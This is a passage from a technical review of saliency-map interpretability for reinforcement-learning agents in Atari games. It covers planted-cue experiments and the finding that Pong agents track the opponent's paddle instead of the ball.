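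The agent could not see any orange because, according to the same paper, every frame was converted to grey before it reached the network. The mountains may still have had a distinctive brightness at dawn, so a weaker version of the claim could be correct. Like the Pinball agent, this one received only four frames at a time, so something on the screen must have prompted it to start driving. The sky and mountains are good candidates, but the researchers did not alter them to check, for example by showing the agent a dawn sky in the middle of the night to see whether it started driving.

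Even if the claim is correct, it does not describe a fault. A human player could reasonably use the sky to tell when the race is about to start, because dawn signals the start in the normal game. Stopping after reaching the target also loses the agent no points. The sky would be a spurious cue only if the race could start at some other time.

The paper also shows that a map can be only loosely connected to behaviour. When 13 cars remained before the target, one gaze moved from the cars to the counter. Yang and colleagues write that the agent "celebrates" early, but report no noticeable change in how it drove.

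### A survey of 46 claims

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how often researchers test claims like these. They reviewed 90 papers that cited the original descriptions of four types of saliency map and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 of them. All 46 relied on bright areas as a sign of what the agent was focusing on. Forty also proposed an explanation for the agent's behaviour, and only three had further experimental evidence.

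| Type of saliency map | Claims | With an explanation | With further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Perturbation, such as blurring | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Hiding whole objects | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Weights inside the network | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 3 |

These numbers depend partly on judgement. Atrey and colleagues use the claim about the displayed score as an example of a proposed explanation, but they mark it as having none in their full list. The claims are also unevenly spread, with 17 of the 46 coming from Yang and colleagues. Counting papers instead of claims gives a similar result, since only two of the 11 included any further evidence.

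Two of the three tested claims come from Annasamy and Sycara (2018), in *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*. They suspected that their agents had memorised situations from training. In Ms. Pac-Man, they placed an extra dot next to a route the agent had taken in training, and the agent passed by without collecting it. In Space Invaders, the agent usually shot from the far left, which worked against a triangular formation of aliens. When they turned the triangle upside down, the agent used the same approach and failed to clear the aliens. Both results come from single, hand-made examples, but the Space Invaders one is more convincing because an agent loses very little by missing one dot.

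The remaining claim, from *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal, 2019), concerns Seaquest, in which the player commands a submarine with a limited supply of oxygen. The researchers generated game images for which the network assigned a high value to a particular action. Many showed low oxygen, even when the action was something other than surfacing. The researchers suspected that the agent had not learned to surface, so they watched several games and found that it died mainly from suffocation rather than collisions.

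None of these three tests began with an ordinary saliency map of a game frame. Rupprecht and colleagues started from generated images. Annasamy and Sycara started from pictures reconstructed from the network's internal memory, which were a poor guide to the agent's behaviour. In Ms. Pac-Man, the actions inferred from them matched the agent's own at most 31% of the time, compared with about 11% for random choice. So arguably none of the survey's claims based on ordinary saliency maps were tested.

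### What the survey criticises

Atrey and colleagues also criticise the conclusions researchers draw from the maps as subjective, because a saliency map contains no definition of a concept such as "aiming" and no way to measure it. The different interpretations of the igloo in Frostbite and the mountains in Enduro illustrate this problem, although the survey does not discuss them. Its list also leaves out the three weak agents.

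Atrey and colleagues also object to claims that no observation could disprove. Their example comes from Seaquest, where the player shoots sharks and enemy submarines and rescues divers. Zahavy and colleagues wrote that one diver was visible in the saliency map "but misunderstood as an enemy and being shot at". Atrey and colleagues ask how anyone could show that an agent had not misunderstood something.

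The main problem here is the wording, which can be fixed by stating, as Atrey and colleagues recommend, which objects are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour should follow. For the diver, the claim could be that the agent responds to divers as it does to sharks, and therefore fires when a diver is ahead. A researcher could count how often it fires at divers, at sharks and into open water. If the rate is the same for all three, the agent is probably firing all the time, whether or not a diver is ahead.

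Zahavy and colleagues had other evidence suggesting that their agent had not learned that divers were worth collecting. The agent never collected more than two divers, and its value estimate did not rise when a diver was available or on board. This evidence does not show that the agent confused divers with enemies.

The Pong and displayed-score claims, by contrast, could be disproved, and Zahavy and colleagues described a suitable test for theirs. The survey lists both claims as untested, along with the one about dawn in Enduro.

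The last criticism, from Atrey and colleagues, is that researchers assume the network understands a game as people do, in terms of objects and causes. Researchers then take a bright patch on a ball as evidence that the agent has a concept of a ball, and a series of bright patches as evidence of a strategy. For example, Yang and colleagues described the mountains as orange, a colour they saw in the picture but the network never received.

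Researchers have continued to interpret maps this way. *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), published a year after the survey, presents Seaquest maps with saliency on the divers and says that the agent "also recognizes the divers" as a source of long-term reward. Zahavy and colleagues had taken a similar bright spot as a sign of misunderstanding. The later agent played better and had collected all six divers in one of the frames shown, which gives some support to the favourable interpretation.

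## Experiments with planted cues

Claims based on saliency maps are hard to check when nobody knows what the agent relies on. Researchers can address this by adding a cue to the screen and training an agent that can succeed by using it, so that they know what the map should show.

### Hint pixels

In every frame, Greydanus and colleagues encoded the most probable action of a strong "expert" agent in a few pixels at the top of the screen. They then trained new agents to predict the expert's actions, which an agent could do either by learning the game or by reading these "hint pixels". Control agents had the same training, but their hint pixels had random values. The researchers called the agents with true hints "overfit".

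Training stopped after three million frames, when all the agents scored at least as well as the human baseline on average. The researchers could not tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but their blur maps showed a clear difference in all three games they tried.

The control agents strengthen this test because they also had hint pixels on the screen. A method that simply marked small, conspicuous objects would have marked the pixels for both kinds of agent.

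The test was also easy, because the cue gave away the whole answer and the agents learned by copying an expert instead of by collecting reward. Greydanus and colleagues do not report giving the overfit agents false hints, which would have shown how much their play depended on the cue. The overfit agents' maps also highlighted the ball in some frames, so the agents may have learned part of the game.

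### The student study

Greydanus and colleagues also asked 31 students at Oregon State University to compare an overfit agent with a control agent in Breakout. The students first watched ordinary videos of the two agents, then the same videos with saliency maps. After each pair of videos, they said which agent had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | Video only | Video with saliency map |
|---|---|---|
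| Control agent | 11 (35.5%) | 18 (58.1%) |
| Overfit agent | 15 (48.4%) | 8 (25.8%) |
| Can't tell | 5 (16.1%) | 5 (16.1%) |

The result rests on a net change of seven students, and its strength depends on individual answers that the paper does not give. If seven students switched to the control agent and none switched away, a split at least that lopsided would occur by chance about once in 64 tries, assuming each switch was equally likely to go either way. If nine switched to the control agent and two switched away, the totals would be the same, but a split at least that lopsided would occur about once in 15 tries.

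Another weakness is that everyone saw the plain version first, so their second answers also reflect a second viewing and perhaps a guess about what the new colours were meant to reveal. A comparison group that watched the plain videos twice would have separated these effects.

The cue was also easy to spot. Students said they changed their minds because one agent attended mainly to "the green dots", which lie outside the playing area and have no part in Breakout. They could also compare the two agents, whereas someone checking a single agent has no control.

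Even so, many students did not reach the right answer. With the maps, 21 students said that the overfit agent mainly used the hint pixels, but only 18 named the control agent as more robust. So at least three students identified the cue but did not conclude that it made the overfit agent less robust than the control agent.

### A background that tracks progress

Games rarely print the right action on the screen. More often, part of the scenery changes as the player makes progress, as the timer and clouds did in the Sonic maps of Song and colleagues. To study this kind of cue, they built artificial tasks in which the agent sees

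o = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

where s is the true situation, such as the position and speed of each moving part. The function f presents s in the same way in every level, while g_θ presents it in a way that depends on the level θ. The function h puts the two side by side. Both parts contain what the agent needs, but anything it learns about reading g_θ is useless in a level with a different code.

A one-number version shows why training does not settle which part the agent uses. Let the correct action be −s, let f(s) = s, and let g_θ(s) be s in some levels and −s in others. Suppose the agent trains on a single level where g_θ(s) = s and uses the rule

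action = −[α f(s) + (1 − α) g_θ(s)].

Every value of α gives the correct action, −s, and so earns the same reward. In a level where g_θ(s) = −s, the action becomes −(2α − 1)s. An agent with α = 1 still acts correctly, one with α = 0.5 does nothing, and one with α = 0 takes the opposite action, s. If training included both kinds of level, only α = 1 would always give the correct action.

Song and colleagues prove a related result for a simple control problem. When there are few training levels and the agent starts from random weights, standard training leaves some dependence on g_θ because nothing in those levels penalises it.

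Song and colleagues also measured how much an agent could memorise by showing it only g_θ. A small network of the kind used in DQN could master 30 levels this way but not 50. A deeper design could master two but not five, and a larger version of it could not master even two. The networks that memorised worst did best on new levels when the agent could see both parts. Song and colleagues suggest that these designs favour general solutions even when nothing in training explicitly calls for them.

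The problem is trivial if a researcher knows which inputs belong to g_θ, because training can then penalise the weights on those inputs. Song and colleagues computed saliency maps for Sonic, where nobody planted the cues, but not for these artificial tasks. Their experiments therefore show how an agent comes to rely on a planted cue, but not whether a saliency map would reveal it.

### The previous action drawn on the screen

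In imitation learning, an agent learns from recordings of an expert instead of from reward. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a program that learns to drive from a camera with a view of the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The program can predict braking very well from the light, but on the road it brakes only if the light is already on.

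They recreated this problem in Pong and two racing games, Enduro and Up'n Down, by drawing a number on each frame to show the expert's previous action. The imitator saw two consecutive frames at a time and was not told where the number was or what it meant. Other imitators with the same design learned from the same recordings without the number.

All the imitators predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on recordings they had not trained on. In Pong, the imitators that saw the number predicted slightly better than the others but scored lower when they played the game themselves. Across the study's tasks, two of which did not use Atari images, imitators with the extra information either needed many more recordings to catch up or never caught up.

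Players often repeat an action for many frames. If an expert does so 95% of the time, an imitator that copies the number showing the previous action will be right on 95% of the recorded frames. When the imitator plays for itself, however, the number shows its own previous action, so it repeats its first action for the rest of the game.

The hint pixels remained correct while the overfit agents played, so those agents' scores did not suffer. The previous action, by contrast, stopped being a good guide as soon as the imitator took over. The imitator scored poorly, which was evidence of a problem but not of its cause.

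### Searching for the cause by playing

de Haan and colleagues found the cause without saliency maps. They first trained a separate network to compress each frame into a short list of numbers, 30 for Pong and Enduro and 50 for Up'n Down. Ideally each number describes one thing, such as the height of a paddle. They then trained a single imitator to work with any subset of the list,

π_G(X) = F(X ⊙ G, G)

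where X is the list, G is a mask of ones and zeros, and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry, so that a zero hides the corresponding number. The network F also receives the mask, which tells it what is missing.

With 30 numbers there are about a billion masks, too many to try one by one. The researchers let the imitator play with different masks and fitted its total reward R with one weight for each number,

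R ≈ w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + b.

A weight is positive if showing this number to the imitator tends to raise the score, and negative if it tends to lower it. As the estimates improve, the search favours masks that look promising, and at the end it keeps the numbers with positive weights.

In Pong and Up'n Down, the resulting imitator did as well as one that used the same compressed frames without the planted number. In Enduro it improved but still did not do as well. To check what the Pong imitator had discarded, the researchers replaced the discarded entries with random values and turned the list back into pictures. The printed digit changed or became unreadable, while the ball and paddles stayed where they were. When they discarded the same number of entries at random, the ball and paddles changed considerably.

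This search works even if nobody suspects the digit, which is an advantage over inspecting a map. But it needs a compressed description that keeps the digit separate from the ball and paddles, which is hard to get. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) reports a larger comparison on 27 Atari games with the previous action drawn in. De Haan and colleagues' method reached a median human-normalised score of 36.2% without any play to guide the choice of mask, compared with 44.1% for plain imitation. Letting the method play helped only slightly. The paper suggests that the compression step may be at fault.

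The same paper proposes hiding whole objects at random during training to keep the imitator from depending on any one of them. This reduces dependence on a cue but does not identify the cue. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the method raised the average score from 3.2 to 14.2. Over all 27 games, the mean human-normalised score rose from 73.2% to 105.6%, but the median rose only from 44.1% to 51.2%, which suggests that a few games produced much of the gain in the mean.

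The researchers also found the problem in Pong without planting a cue. Imitators trained on ordinary frames played badly when the score digits were covered, while those trained with the digits covered could play whether or not the digits were visible. This is better evidence of reliance on the displayed score than the gradient maps of Zahavy and colleagues, although it concerns imitators, not agents trained by reward.

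Knowing the cue makes a remedy much easier to design. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals only with imitators that copy the previous action, and says this narrower aim made its method simpler and more robust. The broader problem remains open. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), each known case has needed either its own fix or an expensive expert to correct the imitator as it acts, and nobody has shown that a fix for one case works on another.

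### When the cue is unknown

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether attribution would reveal a planted cue to someone who did not know what to look for. They used image classifiers instead of game agents. The classifiers judged a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, graded knee arthritis, or identified a dog's breed. The planted cue was a hospital tag, stripes, or a blurred background, and it appeared with only one class in training.

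To have an independent standard for judging the saliency maps, the researchers first confirmed which classifiers relied on a cue. They took pictures that the classifier did not assign to the chosen class, added the cue, and counted how many moved into that class. A classifier counted as "spurious" if more than 85% moved and as "normal" if fewer than 10% moved for every cue and class.

Adebayo and colleagues then tested four attribution methods based on the gradient. One was the plain gradient. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture, Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one, and Guided Backprop discards negative signals as it works back through the network. The team scored each map by its visual similarity to an ideal map that marks only the cue. They describe similarities of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate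 and above 0.75 as high.

| Method | Hands: tag used | Hands: tag ignored | Hands: blur used | Dogs: tag used | Dogs: tag ignored | Dogs: blur used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.35 |

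When a classifier used the tag and the tag was in the picture, the saliency maps marked it fairly well. They mostly failed to mark a blurred background, even though the classifiers relied on it just as heavily.

The false alarms are more worrying. On pictures of dogs, the maps of classifiers that ignored the tag resembled the ideal map almost as closely as the maps of classifiers that used it, and with the plain gradient they resembled it more closely. The similarity measure may exaggerate this, since it also rises when two maps are dark in the same places. Still, someone who saw the tag highlighted could not safely conclude that the classifier relied on it.

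To simulate an unknown cue, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of spurious and normal classifiers on pictures without the cue. If the maps look alike, a user has no warning that anything is wrong. For the tag on hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.75 with Guided Backprop and 0.35 to 0.39 with the other three methods. The researchers concluded that the methods could not conclusively reveal an unknown cue, but most of these similarities are weak by their own scale, so the maps did differ. They also don't report how much the maps of two normal classifiers differ, which is needed to judge whether the difference is meaningful.

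Their conclusion is plausible for a simpler reason. A map cannot mark a tag that is not in the picture, and a user with only one classifier has no second map for comparison. To find the tag, the user must happen to inspect a picture that contains it and ask for the map of the right class.

### What users made of the maps

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Each participant rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group, but not the other, that the classifier might rely on spurious cues.

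People who had no warning and saw only the classifier's predictions gave the spurious classifier a median rating of 4, the same as the normal one. Those who also saw SmoothGrad maps gave the spurious one a 3 and the normal one a 4. The maps seem to have made people more cautious, but a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale rather than a rejection. A warning did not lower the SmoothGrad group's rating any further.

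The spurious classifier received a median of 2 only from participants who had a warning and saw results from concept activation, a method that measures how strongly a class depends on a feature the user illustrates with example pictures. The method works well for checking a suspected cue, but it cannot find cues that nobody has thought to test.

These results are less encouraging than those of the student study, where most participants spotted the hint pixels. The students could compare the spurious agent with a sound one, and the cue was in every frame. Adebayo and colleagues' participants also had to decide whether to recommend a classifier, which requires more than identifying the features it uses.

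### Do bright areas show what a model has learned?

A saliency map may also highlight a tag because the tag stands out in the picture. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 9,600 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs. In one version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the mark helped to tell them apart. In a second version, half of each had the watermark, so it did not help. A third version had no watermarks.

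The researchers trained 25 networks on each version. The networks trained with the helpful watermark learned to use it. Their AUROC, the chance that a network rates a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture, was 0.92 on photographs similar to the training ones but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals. Networks trained on the second version scored about 0.89 in every test.

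Clark and colleagues then computed maps for the same test pictures with and without the watermark, using five attribution methods, including two forms of LRP. They divided the average importance inside the watermarked area by the average over the whole picture. This ratio was about 1 without a watermark and about 2 with one, whichever version the network had trained on. The watermark's presence explained 42% to 72% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method and the networks compared. Whether the watermark had been helpful or useless in training explained only 2% to 3%.

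A further test reversed the arbitrary numerical code for brightness, so that dark pixels had high values. The pictures looked the same and the networks learned equally well, but the result reversed for two of the methods, including one form of LRP, which now assigned the watermark less importance than the same area without it.

Clark and colleagues conclude that attribution mostly reflects conspicuous features of the picture and reveals little about what a model has learned. Their evidence supports this for the methods they tested, with one qualification. The watermark received the most importance in networks trained without watermarks, and it did affect those networks, since their AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.85 on the first version of the collection. A map that marks the watermark therefore correctly shows that it influences the output, but doesn't show that the network learned to use it as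 a cue.

These experiments also cast doubt on LRP's best-known success, finding the source tag on the horse photographs, because LRP might highlight a tag even if the classifier didn't use it. But Lapuschkin and colleagues' edited pictures of the horse and the car still show that the classifier relied on the tag.

Clark and colleagues point out that important objects in Atari games often stand out sharply against a plain background. A map that marks the ball in Pong or Breakout may therefore look convincing for the wrong reason. They did not test game agents or the blur method. The hint-pixel result is some defence of the blur method, because the control agents had the same kind of dots on their screens.

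### From a known cue to an unknown one

The hint-pixel experiment shows that a blur map can reveal a cue that is visible, separate from the rest of the game and decisive for the agent's choice. It is reasonable to expect a blur map to reveal an unknown cue of this kind too. Testers of Atari agents also avoid one difficulty in Adebayo and colleagues' study. They do not have to find an image that contains the cue, because a scoreboard or an opponent's paddle is on the screen in nearly every frame.

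A natural cue is harder to recognise as a fault than a planted one. Hint pixels have no legitimate use, so seeing them highlighted in a saliency map is reason for suspicion, whereas a paddle, a ghost or a mountain could be highlighted for a good reason. Greydanus and colleagues also had control agents that could not benefit from the hints. To train a similar control for a natural cue, a researcher would have to scramble that cue, which requires already suspecting it.

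A fairer test would plant one of several cues in some agents and none in others, then give the maps to people who did not know which cue, if any, each agent had. Counting both the cues they found and their false alarms would show how well the maps help people find cues. None of these studies ran such a test on game agents, but the planted shortcuts in language-model agents, covered in a later section, allow the same kind of test.

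De Haan and colleagues' search doesn't require researchers to suspect a particular cue beforehand, but it works only if relying on the cue lowers the score. An agent trained by reward may rely on a cue that works perfectly throughout the ordinary game, and the score in that game would then give no basis for discarding it.

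## Pong agents that follow the opponent's paddle

The Pong agents that Delfosse and colleagues studied relied on a cue of this kind, the opponent's paddle, and played terribly without it.

Saliency maps did not reveal the problem. For agents that learn from pixels, the maps marked the ball and both paddles, as one would expect of an agent playing properly. Researchers discovered the problem through a different kind of agent, whose rules a person can read.

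### An agent with readable rules

The design is called a successive concept bottleneck agent, or SCoBot. A concept bottleneck is a stage at which a model has to express everything it passes on in terms that people understand, such as the position of a ball. A SCoBot works in this order:

frame → objects → relations → action

The method starts by turning the frame into a list of objects, which in Pong are the ball, the two paddles and the two score displays. Each entry gives the object's type, size, colour and orientation, and its position now and one step earlier. Delfosse and colleagues used OCAtari, a program that reads the positions from the console's memory, instead of training a network to find the objects in the picture.

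Fixed formulas then use the list to compute relations, such as the ball's speed or the vertical distance between two objects. A small neural network with two layers of 64 units learns to choose actions from these numbers. It trains on reward for 20 million frames with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that changes the policy in small steps.

Finally, an algorithm called VIPER converts the network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. Each question compares one number with a threshold. In Pong, for example, one question is whether the vertical distance from the opponent's paddle to the player's exceeds 24 pixels.

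The researchers start with a network because it is easier to train, then replace it with a tree that is easier to read. The tree depends more on the relations because it compares one number at a time, so it cannot work out a distance from two positions as a network can. Removing the relations made the tree agents worse in six of nine games and the network agents worse in only one.

The readable agent's rules let it play Pong about as well as a pixel-based agent trained by the same method. It averaged 17.2 points, compared with 16.4 for the pixel-based agent, 14.6 for the human reference player and −20.7 for random play.

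### The rule in the tree

Delfosse and colleagues traced the tree's decision in one Pong position. The decision depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles, and they concluded that the agent was "largely ignoring" the ball. Puzzled by this, they looked more closely at the opponent and found that it follows the ball's height with a small delay.

A single path shows how the tree decides in one kind of position, and other paths may use the ball. The overview diagram in the same paper lists four sample rules. Three compare the player's paddle with the ball, and one compares it with the opponent. The diagram may be simplified. Counting how often each rule decides the action would give better evidence than one path.

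The height of the opponent's paddle closely tracks the height of the ball. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes the opponent's program as a simple rule, which moves the paddle down if the ball is below it and up if the ball is above it. Delfosse and colleagues had an agent play at random for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, was 99.6%, and the Spearman correlation, which compares only their rank order, was 99.5%. Kendall's coefficient was 96.4%, which means that in about 98% of pairs of recorded moments, the moment with the higher ball also had the higher opponent's paddle.

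These figures come from games against a player that misses almost every ball. A skilled agent wins its points when the opponent fails to reach the ball, so the correlation in its games is probably somewhat lower. It would still be high while the ball travels towards the agent, which is when the agent needs to know where the ball is going. The small delay does little harm because the agent's paddle is 16 pixels tall.

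This explains why the cue works, but not why an agent would prefer it to the ball. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the opponent's paddle is more reliable because the ball flickers on the screen. That is plausible for agents that learn from pixels. It is less convincing for the readable agent, which got object positions from the console's memory, unless OCAtari also loses track of the ball when it flickers.

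### Hiding the opponent

The tree described only the readable agent. A pixel-based agent might have learned to watch the ball instead, so Delfosse and colleagues tested both kinds of agent on altered versions of Pong.

In the first version, the opponent plays as usual but is invisible. Both kinds of agent and several DQN agents fell to about the level of random play. The ball was still visible, so an agent that used it to position its paddle should have been able to return it.

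The low scores with an invisible opponent might reflect the unfamiliar image rather than reliance on the opponent's position. The pixel-based agents had never seen a frame of normal play without a second paddle, and a neural network can respond unpredictably to an image unlike any in its training. This objection is weaker for the readable agent, because we can read the rule that uses the opponent.

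### Stopping the opponent

The second version, known as the lazy opponent, keeps every object visible. After returning the ball, the opponent stays still until the agent hits the ball back, then moves normally again.

In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) made this version by overwriting values in the console's memory while the game runs, because the source code of Atari games is not public. Two memory cells hold the opponent's height, but only one of them moves the paddle when changed. The game replaces any new value in the other at the next step. At each step, their program compares the ball's last two positions, and if the ball is heading for the agent, it puts the opponent back where it was when it hit the ball.

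PPO agents trained on the ordinary game averaged a score of 16.0 in that game and −12.6 against the lazy opponent. The score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, and a game ends when one player reaches 21, so −12.6 is roughly a 21 to 8 loss.

PPO agents trained on the altered game averaged 18.1, so it is playable. It should also be slightly easier than the original, because the opponent no longer follows the ball and may have farther to move to reach the agent's return. Human players averaged −13.7 in the original game and −12.2 in the altered one, but this is only weak evidence that the altered game is easier, since the averages may come from as few as three people, who lost heavily in both versions.

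The objection about unfamiliar images mostly does not apply to the lazy opponent, because every object is still on screen with its usual shape and colour. Only the combination of positions is new, with the ball approaching the agent at one height while the opponent stands still at another. An agent that positioned its paddle by the ball alone would be unaffected, so the drop in score shows that the opponent's position influences what the agents do.

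It does not quite show that the agents use the opponent as a substitute for the ball, because the unusual combination might confuse a network in some other way. An agent that uses the opponent as a substitute should move its paddle towards the height where the opponent has stopped, while a confused agent could move anywhere. The published scores record only that the agents missed, so recordings of where their paddles went would help distinguish the two explanations.

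### Not every agent fails equally

Two later papers tested more kinds of agent against the lazy opponent. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues tested six kinds, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) tested four of those six. Every agent in the table trained on ordinary Pong and played with sticky actions. The scores are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the game scores.

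| Agent | Six-agent test: ordinary | Six-agent test: lazy | Four-agent test: ordinary | Four-agent test: lazy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | 16.6 | −3.9 |
| M-DQN, a variant of DQN | 20 | −16 | 17.4 | −6.9 |
| i-DQN, another variant | 19 | −18 | not tested | not tested |
| C51, which predicts a range of outcomes | 5 | −13 | 10.8 | 1.3 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | 16.9 | −7.1 |
| IMPALA, which has a larger network | 9 | 6 | not tested | not tested |

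Every score fell, but by very different amounts. IMPALA lost only three points, and the uncertainty ranges for its two scores overlap, so there is little evidence that it relies on the opponent. C51 lost 18 points in one paper and about nine in the other. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues found that C51 dropped only from 20.8 to 18.0 without sticky actions.

The DQN and C51 agents in both papers came from the same public collection, but their scores differ even in the ordinary game, possibly because the papers used different saved versions of the agents or different test settings. Pong agents commonly rely on the opponent, but how strongly is uncertain, and some seem to do so very little.

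### Why the maps looked right

Delfosse and colleagues computed saliency maps for PPO and DQN agents on ordinary Pong. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested that the agents were tracking the ball and aiming it past the opponent. But the same DQN agents could not return the ball when the opponent was invisible.

A made-up agent illustrates how this can happen. It is much simpler than any real network. It aims its paddle at the height

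aim = 0.3 × ball height + 0.7 × opponent height

and moves up or down to get there. In ordinary play, the ball might be at 100 and the opponent at 98. The agent aims at 30 + 68.6 = 98.6, and its paddle easily covers the ball. If the opponent has stopped at 40, the agent aims at 30 + 28 = 58. The ball goes past 42 pixels away.

Removing one object at a time from the ordinary position gives a saliency map. If the agent treats a missing object as if it were at 50, removing the ball moves its aim from 98.6 to 83.6, and removing the opponent moves it from 98.6 to 65. Half the squared change, the measure used for blur maps, is 112.5 for the ball and 564.5 for the opponent. The agent's own paddle also matters, because the agent needs its position to know which way to move it. The map therefore highlights all three objects, as the maps of the real agents did.

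In this example the opponent is five times as bright as the ball, but a good player's map could look similar. Delfosse and colleagues explain that a shot is most likely to beat the opponent if it comes off the outer three pixels of the paddle. Once a good player's paddle is level with the ball, the player only has to decide which end of the paddle to use. The best choice depends on where the opponent is, so the opponent could well be the brightest object on the map at that moment.

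The map shows that both agents use the opponent's position, but not what they use it for. Moving the opponent instead of removing it would reveal the difference. If the opponent moves up by 10 pixels and the ball stays where it is, the made-up agent aims 7 pixels higher. The good player might switch to the other end of its paddle, but would stay within reach of the ball.

The example also shows that even a small reliance on the opponent can make an agent play badly. If the opponent stops 60 pixels above or below the ball and has weight w in the formula, the agent's aim is off by 60w pixels. The paddle extends 8 pixels either side of its centre, so the agent misses once w is above about 0.13. An agent that gave the ball a weight of 0.8 and the opponent only 0.2 would aim 12 pixels off and miss by 4. A collapse in the score does not by itself show that the pixel-based agents ignore the ball,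 because they could still be using it fairly heavily.

Researchers could estimate how much weight the agent really gives the ball and the opponent by placing them at many unrelated heights and recording where the agent moves its paddle. *JAXtari* would make this fairly easy, because it lets them move an object after any step of the game. It also has Pong modifications with a lazy opponent and a random one. Agents trained on the original Atari games do not transfer directly to it, but training a new agent from pixels for 100 million steps takes less than an hour on one graphics processor.

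### Removing the opponent from the inputs

A SCoBot receives an explicit list of objects, so Delfosse and colleagues could fix the problem simply by deleting the opponent from the list and training a new agent. The new agent averaged 17.5 points in the ordinary game, compared with 17.2 for the original, and it could also play when the opponent was invisible.

They had also removed colours, orientation and several relations that seemed unnecessary, so the two scores do not isolate the effect of deleting the opponent. But the new agent never receives the opponent's position, so its success shows that an agent can win at Pong without that information. According to Delfosse and colleagues, it wins by returning steep shots that are hard to catch.

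After this repair, the agent can no longer aim away from the opponent. That loss is negligible in Pong, but in another game the agent might need the misleading object. Someone also has to know which object to delete, and here the tree provided that information.

A pixel-based agent has no list to edit, so one alternative is to train it against the lazy opponent, which is a poor guide to the approaching ball. Agents can learn to play well under those conditions, as the PPO score of 18.1 shows.

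Delfosse and colleagues also gave a SCoBot extra reward for keeping its paddle level with the ball, mainly to speed up learning. An untrained agent playing at random needs about 2,230 steps to win its first point in Pong, and the extra reward cut this to about 820. They report that agents trained this way did not rely on the opponent.

It is not obvious why the extra reward works, since the opponent is nearly always level with the ball and an agent that followed the opponent would collect most of the reward too. The small delay in the opponent's movements may make the ball the better guide, but there could be other reasons. The researchers give no scores for these agents against a hidden or lazy opponent.

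### Masking everything but the objects

Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues found a fix that doesn't require anyone to first suspect that the agent relies on the opponent's paddle. Their method, OCCAM, blanks out everything in the frame except the objects, then gives the result to an ordinary image-processing network. They tried four versions. Object masks keep each object as it looks in the game. Binary masks replace each object with a white box, and class masks use a different shade for each type of object. Planes put each type of object in a separate image.

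They compared these with plain pixels and with a list of object properties that included the opponent. All the agents trained with PPO for 40 million frames on ordinary Pong, with three training runs for each kind of input. Without sticky actions, agents with every kind of input reached the maximum score of 21 in the ordinary game.

| Input | Lazy opponent | Lazy opponent, sticky actions | Hidden opponent |
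|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pixels | −4.4 | −7.1 | not reported |
| Object masks | 20.0 | 12.1 | 21.0 |
| Binary masks | 11.3 | 11.6 | 21.0 |
| Class masks | 8.3 | 2.6 | 21.0 |
| Planes | 12.4 | 16.9 | 21.0 |
| List of object properties | −21.0 | −19.3 | −20.9 |

All four masks helped, but it is hard to say which is best because object masks did best without sticky actions, planes did best with them, and the uncertainty ranges are wide. For binary masks without sticky actions, the range is −2 to 20, possibly because some training runs produced an agent that relied on the opponent and others did not.

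The hidden-opponent scores also weaken the objection about unfamiliar images. The masked agents had never seen a game without a second paddle either, but they still scored 21, so a missing paddle is not enough to confuse this type of network. The comparison is imperfect because masked frames are simpler than ordinary ones, but it makes general confusion a less likely explanation for the earlier failures.

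The agents that received a list did worst, even though their input was the most like a person's description of the game. In a list, the opponent's height is as easy to use as the ball's. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues argue that an image-processing network has a built-in bias toward combining things that are close together. The ball is next to the agent's paddle when the agent hits it, while the opponent is on the far side of the screen. The researchers also cite earlier work suggesting that networks tend to rely on the easiest feature to extract, even if another is more informative.

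This is a better explanation of why masks beat the list than of why they beat plain pixels. The pixel-based agents had the same type of network, with the same bias toward nearby things, and Pong has very little background to remove. Masking may help by making the tiny ball stand out more, which would fit the idea about easily extracted features. One could test this by brightening the ball in ordinary frames during training and changing nothing else.

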